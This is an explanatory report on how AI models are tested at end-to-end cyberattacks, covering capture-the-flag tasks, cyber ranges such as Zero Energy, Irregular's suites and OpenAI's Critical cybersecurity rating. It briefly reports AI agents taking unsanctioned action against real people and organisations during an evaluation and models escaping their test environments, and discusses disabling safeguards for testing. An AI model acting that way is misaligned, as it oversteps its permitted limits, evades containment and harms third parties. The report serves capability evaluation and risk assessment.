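# Limits of AI systems at end-to-end exploitation: reliability, context, tools and realistic testing

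## What is end-to-end exploitation, and how are AI systems tested on it?

End-to-end exploitation means carrying out an entire attack on a computer system, from a starting position to a verified compromise, without human help along the way. Here, a person gives an AI system the starting position and a goal, and the AI must work out the steps in between.

AI developers treat this ability as a threshold for concern. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by devising and executing new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary evaluations of its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. Firmer conclusions are difficult partly because most of the evidence comes from tests, which differ greatly in how much of the attack the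 model has to carry out itself.

### Flaws, exploits and the course of an intrusion

An attack needs a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make a system behave against its owner's wishes. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions, many of which cover weak procedures and controls as well as faulty software. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, divides vulnerabilities into unintended flaws, features that attackers misuse, and user errors such as leaving a default password unchanged.

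An exploit is the code or series of actions that turns a vulnerability into an effect, such as reading a private file. A vulnerability cannot always be exploited. For example, *FrontierCyber*, which describes a test suite from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, notes that the faulty code may not run in the system as installed, or that nothing an attacker sends may reach it.

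A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and NIST's *zero day attack* also includes hardware flaws. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains that once the flaw becomes public, it is called a one-day or n-day. By then the maker usually has a fix, but each machine stays exposed until its owner installs it. The distinction matters for testing because a model's training data may include advisories, fixes and write-ups about a one-day.

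Intrusions happen in stages. NCSC's model has four (survey, delivery, breach and affect), while ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists fifteen separate goals. A simpler version is enough for reading test results. The attacker first finds the target's exposed services, which are programs that answer requests over a network. The attacker then breaks into one of them to gain a foothold, meaning access to a machine inside the network, and moves between machines, collecting passwords and permissions, until one machine lets the attacker reach the goal. The order is not strict, and NCSC notes that persistent attackers may repeat stages as they probe for weaknesses that bring them closer.

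Suppose a company runs a small web service for sharing documents, and a programming error lets outsiders read private files, one of which contains an employee's password. A tester could give an AI system the service's address, tell it that the service has a file-reading flaw, and ask it to return a secret string from one of the files. Or the tester could place the same service, unlabelled, among two hundred others on a network and make a payroll database three machines away the goal. The first test only requires the AI system to exploit a flaw it has been told about. The second also requires it to notice the service, find the flaw, recognise that the password file is worth more than the rest, work out which machine accepts the password, and continue from there to the database.

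### Agents, budgets and safeguards

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a system, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In each step of the loop, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. The tools may be just a command line or may include programs built for security work.

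Each attempt also has a limit, usually a token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, so the budget caps how much text the agent can get through before the attempt ends. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives limits of 2.5 million tokens for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. The results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were still improving as its budget approached 100 million tokens, so some of its failures at that limit may simply have been unfinished attempts.

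Testers often switch off a model's safeguards before they begin. Developers train public models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and add filters outside the model to block them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through a programme for defenders, responded to 95%. These rates don't measure whether the models succeeded, but they show that a test of ordinary Sol on such requests would mostly count refusals and reveal little about its skill. Axios also reports that Sol responded to 2% without its system-level guardrails. This suggests that most refusals come from the model itself, so removing only the outer filters may not be enough to test its skill.

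AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute disables some safety filters and gives agents access to the open internet to assess what models can do and whether someone could misuse them for cyberattacks. This practice carries risk. The report covers a routine evaluation in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they would be in public deployment, so a member of the public may be able to get much less from the models than the results suggest.

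### From quizzes to working networks

The earliest tests were multiple-choice quizzes. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* traces a progression from these to challenges from hacking competitions and then to more complex exercises. A quiz about the document service would describe how the service behaves and ask which kind of flaw that indicates. A right answer shows knowledge, but the model never has to take any action, deal with a failed command or interpret raw output.

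In a capture-the-flag task, the player connects to a vulnerable server, exploits its flaw and returns a hidden string called a flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these tasks as appealing to testers because a computer can grade an attempt by comparing two strings, and because many people have already tried them in public competitions, which provides a free human baseline. The labelled version of the document service is a capture-the-flag task.

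Ghanem lists many shortcomings in these tasks. Solutions to the public ones circulate online. The targets are nearly always Linux servers, and the networks are flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other and a quick scan reveals the layout. Few tasks contain meaningful false trails or the monitoring that might catch a careless intruder. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides how far an agent got. Ghanem blamed these defects mostly on habit in how people build the tasks and thought testers could fix each one. Even so, a high score is weaker evidence of end-to-end ability than it seems. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, but AISI said that even these test specific skills in isolation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

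Other tests use past flaws in real software. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent searches code that often spans thousands of files and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The 898 instances in *ExploitGym* start later in the attack. The agent receives a known vulnerability and must use it to run unauthorised code, which it proves by retrieving a protected flag. A second AI system checks that the agent used the supplied flaw rather than an easier one nearby. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) draws on 40 bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws) worth between $10 and $30,485, and has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

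In a test of this kind, the document service would be a real product with a published bug, but the rest of the intrusion would be missing. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that such benchmarks mainly measure work on individual vulnerabilities and do not cover techniques such as moving between machines. Because the bug is public, a model that succeeds may have reasoned its way to the exploit, adapted a published one or remembered it, and Irregular warns that a success can mix all of these.

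A cyber range adds a network to the test. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built simulations in which machines, services and vulnerabilities form a chain that begins at initial network access. The document service can now sit unmarked among other machines, and the password in its files can give access to one of them. AISI estimates that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

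Most ranges still simplify real attacks. Many give the agent a foothold at the start, so they don't test the break-in. Ghanem defended this choice for AISI's early ranges, saying that attackers have many ways to get initial access and that the institute wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. Liu and colleagues test both stages, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications for the break-in and 156 internal machines across 8 ranges for what follows, but they score the two stages as separate tracks. Designers also tend to plant a route to the goal, which guarantees the agent a way through that a real intruder might not have. AISI built its newer Zero Energy range without a planted route, although according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) a setup error there gave the model a head start. The largest omission is usually an active defender. The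 ranges that AISI used for Mythos Preview had none, and they did not penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations that include active defenders.

Tests on unmodified real software have no planted flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests agents against current phones, databases and other products with their normal protections in place. Every model gets the same environment, objective and configuration (starting position, tools, information and budget), but can choose its own route to the objective. To test the document service this way, a tester would install its latest version, with no known flaws, and ask the agent to obtain a private file.

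The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard the task is or whether it has a solution. Irregular estimates the difficulty in advance and revises the estimate after seeing how models perform. Once someone publishes a flaw, the test also changes from discovering a bug to exploiting a known one, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the suite at the same time. Most of its published examples involve one device or one piece of software and don't cover how an attack spreads through an organisation. Irregular lists larger networks and pressure from detection systems as possible extensions.

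An authorised test of a working network, known as penetration testing, comes closest to a real attack. NIST's *penetration testing* describes evaluators who mimic real-world attacks, often on real systems and data. In such a test, the document service would belong to a real company, with employees using it and perhaps a security team watching the logs. But the owner's permission comes with limits that a criminal would ignore, and a tester cannot reset a working company for a second attempt. Irregular's objection to hunting for bugs in the wild also applies, because the outcome depends on the choice of system, the timing, the operator's setup and luck. The result is therefore a poor basis for comparing models, even though it is strong evidence about one case.

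### The model's share and the test's share

Penetration testers have long separated how realistic a test is from how much information the tester gets, as IEEE's *Penetration Testing* sets out. In a black-box test, the tester learns only the identity of the target; in a white-box test, the tester receives source code and network diagrams; a grey-box test falls between them. A white-box test of a working network can therefore supply more information than a puzzle that comes with few details.

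Some AI benchmarks now deliberately vary how much help an agent gets. Liu and colleagues give an agent only the address of a web application, or add the pages that contain flaws, or add both those pages and the type of each flaw. For the document service, these three levels would be "here is a website", "look at the download page" and "the download page lets outsiders read files". BountyBench has a similar scale, from discovering a zero-day to exploiting one specified bug. An agent running the same model might fail with the least help and succeed with the most.

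Tests supply models with more than information, so it can be hard to tell how much of a success or failure is due to the model and how much to what the test supplied. On Irregular's hardest set of isolated tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to better reasoning and training data together with changes in scaffolds and tools, but the overall score does not separate their effects. Failures can also mislead. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

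## How often do AI systems complete a whole attack on a simulated network?

In April 2026, the best model that AISI had tested completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a harder network in every run that finished. The two results come from different networks, so the percentages alone don't measure how far the models improved. These are AISI's results over the year, counting only attempts that reached the final goal:

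| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
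| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network) to control of the whole network. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately included a route from there to full control.

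Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts in April. AISI counted an average of 22 completed steps across the ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Counting steps helps testers compare models that rarely finish, but it can make a failure look like a near-success. An agent that stops after step 30 has completed 94% of the steps but still doesn't control the network. The average number of steps also hides differences between a model's attempts. A model that always stopped at step 22 would get the same score as Mythos Preview without ever completing the attack.

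OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. On an AISI chart that The Decoder reproduced, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both reached about 22 steps. With ten attempts per model, one more success raises the rate by ten percentage points, so these figures can't establish which model was better.

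Skill at separate tasks doesn't guarantee a complete attack. Digital Watch reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. But when AISI gave GPT-5.4 ten attempts at The Last Ones, which requires connecting many steps into one attack, it finished none of them.

Near-perfect results on long isolated tasks did not fully carry over to whole attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest isolated tasks every time. Each would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. But the best result on The Last Ones at that point was 6 of 10. Length may explain some of the difference, because the longest isolated task takes an estimated 12 hours and the range takes 20. AISI adds that its ranges require sustained planning, which a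 self-contained task may not.

A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview achieved the 6 completions in 10 attempts. It completed The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI had tested in April, though chance could explain a good part of that difference. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Its three completions are much better evidence of how the model handles an industrial environment than the April result, because the April version got stuck in the office-computing part of that range.

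AISI concluded that a later version of an existing model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best systems can do. A published success rate therefore applies only to the model version tested, and it may be out of date before the developer releases a model with a new name.

Neither range had defenders, so AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access.

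### Zero Energy

AISI's next reported range, Zero Energy, had stronger protection. It simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. According to Thesis9, the network follows many standard defensive practices. The design work included threat modelling, working out in advance how an attacker might get in and what would stop them. Designing, building and securing the range took five months.

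Nobody had planted a route to the goal, so the models succeeded by finding accidental weaknesses, which any network of this kind may contain. Their success is therefore better evidence that a model can discover an attack than success along a planted route would be.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut the other run short. Excluding that run seems reasonable, but GPT-6 Astra's success rate would be 92% even if it counted as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt.

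Successful runs typically took most of a day or longer. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both work out to roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model seems to have cost less mainly because it finished sooner. The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, about a third of its median.

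Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares breaking into a network with building one. A useful comparison would use the time skilled people take to attack Zero Energy. AISI's 20-hour estimate applies only to The Last Ones, and the institute says it can't put a precise number on how much harder the new range is.

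AISI was also impressed that both versions of Astra formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. It called this original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A model that has to experiment to find an unplanned route is less likely to be repeating a published solution.

#### What the models did not have to do

In the 23 successful runs, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The results therefore don't show that Astra could have broken into Zero Energy from outside.

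The error matters less for comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, so extra access can't fully explain Astra's success. The Last Ones also starts with access to the network, so the two ranges' starting positions are more alike than AISI had planned. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

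Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for attacks and responding to them. AISI says the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. This is a large omission because runs typically lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given an attentive team a long time to notice the intruder and cut it off.

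The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this could have made the attack easier or harder. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in, but also more to search. Real employees make mistakes that an intruder can use, but they also sometimes report things that look odd.

AISI kept internet access off throughout, which probably made the task harder because the models could not look up documentation or download missing tools. The restriction may also partly explain why they built their own.

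Finally, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so people using the public version shouldn't expect 12 successes in 12 runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI told the Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help.

AISI says that Sol might have solved the Zero Energy range with more time, a larger token budget or different prompting. Its failures show that it was much less capable than either Astra model under these conditions, but not that it was incapable of solving the range.

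#### A floor on ability

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much in this environment and, the institute believes, probably more. The scores can't measure how much more, since a model that solves a range every time can improve only in time and cost. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

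A model that can compromise the Zero Energy range has at least the skills needed to do so, whatever the range leaves out. Those skills may still not be enough against a real company's network if someone responds to the attack or the model has to get in from outside.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, presents the models' progress as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency also warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of recognised security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection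 helps only if someone responds in time.

Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November, which describes the models' tests and risks, rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. AISI says the Zero Energy result supports this rating by showing that the models can carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. OpenAI also rates a model as Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws across many hardened, real-world critical systems, which a test on a single simulated network can't show.

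### Success across different scenarios

Twelve successes on one network show that a model can repeat an attack there, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on another network, where it might find no weakness or need different skills. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of ten multi-stage scenarios, covers more of that variation.

Irregular extracts from real incidents the decisions the attackers faced and the constraints they worked under. It arranges these in an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step depends on, and builds a new environment around the tree. The company keeps the scenarios private and doesn't reuse published puzzles, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

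The environments can include features that Zero Energy lacks, such as monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions, simulated employees whose wariness depends on their role, or recordings of simulated meetings that contain information the agent needs. An agent can make a good technical decision and still fail because it misjudged a person or lost track of what it had already changed.

Irregular acknowledges that even these environments can't fully reproduce a working organisation. It also says its method for measuring how errors build up over a long attempt is coarse. These weaknesses affect the count of successes less than they affect explanations of why models fail.

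In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, but it did not solve them reliably. It scored zero on one scenario and 59% overall, so if every scenario counts equally, it averaged about 66% on the other nine and failed about a third of its attempts on them. Because one success counts as solving a scenario, making more attempts also raises the expected number solved. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

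GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have both taken Irregular's isolated network tasks, CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy, which makes it possible to compare their results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular's isolated network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | no completed attempts | 11 of 11 |

The two models look almost equal on the isolated tasks, and differ clearly only when they have to sustain a longer attack. One failed Zero Energy every time and the other solved it every time, which a buyer or regulator who saw only the first row would have little reason to expect.

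GPT-6 Astra's results are also odd because it did better on AISI's hardest range than on Irregular's scenarios. One possible explanation is that all of its Zero Energy runs took place on one network, whose weaknesses it happened to be able to exploit, while CyScenarioBench averages over ten scenarios, at least one of which it never solved. CyScenarioBench's simulated employees and reactive monitoring, which Zero Energy lacks, may also have caused failures. Finally, the median Zero Energy run lasted nearly two days, and a model with less time might have abandoned some attacks that it could have finished. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

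Irregular and AISI also seem to disagree about hardened targets. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI counts the same model's success on Zero Energy as a new attack on a hardened one. Both can be right if "hardened" covers a range of difficulty. Zero Energy followed many good defensive practices, but it had a misconfiguration and nobody responding to alerts, so it is probably easier to attack than the targets Irregular had in mind. The disagreement matters for OpenAI's threshold because the amount of evidence for a Critical rating depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

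### Which models are still unreliable?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were reliable on Zero Energy when they had a foothold, faced no human defenders and ran with their safeguards off. Their exact success rate is uncertain even with a perfect score, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time would still complete 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time. But even 80% would be far above what any model had achieved on the easier ranges in the spring.

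GPT-6 Astra fails 41% of its attempts across CyScenarioBench's varied scenarios, which makes it unreliable in the ordinary sense, even if it is dependable on one network. Irregular's assessment doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster and cheaper on Zero Energy and may also do better on these scenarios.

GPT-5.6 Sol is more clearly unreliable, given its 27% average and its failures on Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview are also unreliable, since they finished a small, weakly defended network in between 2 and 6 of every 10 attempts. An unreliable model can still be useful to someone who can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one completion. A real attacker's chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted the target or if the same obstacle stopped the model each time.

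Models from other companies are harder to compare because AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test those of other laboratories later. Comparing Astra's December scores with Mythos Preview's May scores would not isolate the difference between companies, because the scores also reflect seven months of progress and different ranges. Mythos Preview improved between April and May, so its spring results are poor evidence about what Anthropic's models can do now.

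KBY Technologies says that AISI's reporting puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly four to six months behind the best models. If that gap applies to whole attacks, the strongest open-weight models in December would be roughly as capable as the leading models of June to August. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in that period, could not solve Zero Energy. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

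## How often do they succeed against real software and working networks?

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, but it solved only 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) on the same version of the suite. Some of the challenges may have no solution, because nobody planted flaws in the products.

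### Real products in FrontierCyber

Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Except at the Elite level, predicted difficulty did not match the results well. Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol's rate hardly changed from Easy to Hard. Perhaps the predictions reflect what slows down a human researcher, which may not be what stops a model. These rates fit the total of 86 only if Easy challenges make up less than a third of the suite, which is why Astra's overall rate is so far below 63%.

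Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but seven is too few to show much. Elite challenges are probably harder for it than Hard ones, because if it could solve both equally often, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. However, a model that could solve one in five Elite challenges would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

The total also combines challenges that require the model to discover a new flaw with others that it can solve by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so Astra's 86 solutions are not 86 zero-days. The count also doesn't show how reliably Astra could repeat each solution.

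OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without public internet access. Irregular estimated that, across all its test suites, a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

Astra did find several zero-days. Irregular is disclosing them privately to the parties concerned and has described three in general terms.

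One of the three flaws was in a widely used open-source database and affected several release lines, including the latest. Astra's exploit ran code on the server with the database's own permissions. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could use the flaw to access the data stored there. Of the three cases, this one seems closest to something an intruder could use directly.

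The second was in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, a standard protection that isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary installation, an attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox, so Astra completed only part of a browser attack.

The third was on an up-to-date mobile device, where an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. An attacker would first have to get an app onto the device and obtain that permission.

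These discoveries are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in products people use, since there were no published solutions for it to reproduce. They are weaker evidence of end-to-end exploitation, because each involves only one product. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

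### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's own tests included successes on targets it calls hardened, and these results contributed to its decision to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either build zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

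Only the second condition requires end-to-end exploitation. A model could meet the first by breaking into individual products without ever moving through a network.

OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical. When it first said that Astra might be Critical, on 7 August, it did not specify which condition was at issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). It confined Astra to test environments with restricted network access and paused development work outside them. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

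#### Tests on a browser and an operating system

The most direct evidence comes from two tests on widely used software, a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional agents that can work on parts of a problem. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

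In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then played a small part by determining that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections and asking it to adapt the exploit. Astra succeeded against the official version after another 12 hours. When the browser opened a file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, so it included the step missing from Irregular's browser case.

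In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to use this exploit.

OpenAI describes one successful result for each target, which shows that Astra can break into such software but not how often it would. Irregular recorded no successes against fully hardened targets, but its tests used different targets and ran without internet access, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

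#### Benchmarks behind the rating

OpenAI also used benchmarks, which give success rates but cover narrower tasks. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges involving software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. The model receives the source code and must retrieve a protected flag. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved 1.

Astra solved four of five challenges on runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of fourteen on file parsers, and one of three on proxies that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround these components, so solving a challenge does not by itself mean breaking out of the company's systems.

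Another set contained 20 serious flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI built it from recent disclosures because it worried that Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench partly reflected exposure to older flaws in training. Astra achieved code execution much more often than Sol on the new set, and found and used two zero-days in the process. OpenAI notes that Astra's benchmark results reflect the access defenders get through its Daybreak Blue programme, which differs from the default public configuration.

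A third benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, so the model is unlikely to have seen them before. Given four tries at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The skill is useful for finding flaws in commercial software, but the tasks don't involve attacking anything.

#### Does the evidence meet the threshold?

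There is strong evidence for the first condition's requirement that AI systems find and exploit zero-days with little human help. There is less evidence that they can do this in "many" critical systems, because the detailed public cases cover only a handful of products, and generalising from them requires some judgement. The second condition had less support in September, when CyScenarioBench was the system card's main test of long attacks.

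Neither condition sets a minimum success rate. A model that fails most of the time could still qualify if its successes covered enough hardened systems, so Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber is compatible with a Critical rating. The rating is a warning about what the model can do and doesn't imply that it usually succeeds.

The outside evidence for the second condition is stronger with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed the Critical assessment from others included for information. Two weeks later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the successes on Zero Energy, which had no planted route.

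### Newer results from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November, OpenAI released a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra to approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says this version was trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

The largest exploit counts come from GPT-6 Cyber. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 exploits with the same scaffold.

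That is an exploit for 55% of the flaws the model had already reproduced. The figure excludes any flaws it tried and failed to reproduce, so it is not a success rate for the whole process. The comparison with Sol is more informative, because a nearly sixfold increase with the same scaffold is hard to attribute to better tools.

GPT-6 Cyber also produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes. This is a check from outside OpenAI, but a test that demonstrates a flaw may fall well short of an exploit that takes over a browser.

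The model often failed even when it started from a known flaw. Bot Mutiny reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so some of the failures may have come close to a working exploit.

Anthropic's latest models are Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Organisations doing security work can apply for access to Mythos.

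Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at discovering vulnerabilities and less prone to escaping its test environment. The second finding concerns the model's behaviour, so the model may still be just as able to escape.

The previous version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported in September, including ExploitGym and a test on Firefox 147. Comparisons between Anthropic's own models can't show whether Mythos would do better than Astra on real software.

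### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

A working network has problems that a single product doesn't, such as permissions that interact in unintended ways. Controlled tests on such networks are rare, but models have attacked real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, in which a misconfiguration had connected a test to the internet.

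AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which the institute's staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy was separate from the live version and held no real data, but the live version had the same weaknesses.

AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. The attacker would then try to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

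The staff asked a coding agent to review the source code and ran an autonomous agent inside the staging environment. A security researcher also directed a model, approving each action before it ran.

Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found a previously unknown misconfiguration that exposed other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps and required no action from the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in usage, and the whole project's usage cost less than £1,000.

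This is close to end-to-end exploitation, apart from the initial foothold. The autonomous agent also succeeded, so the attack didn't depend on a person steering the model. AISI reports what the models found but not how many attempts they made, so the exercise gives no success rate.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already handled some of the rest. The review was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time, because only experienced engineers could sort the reports.

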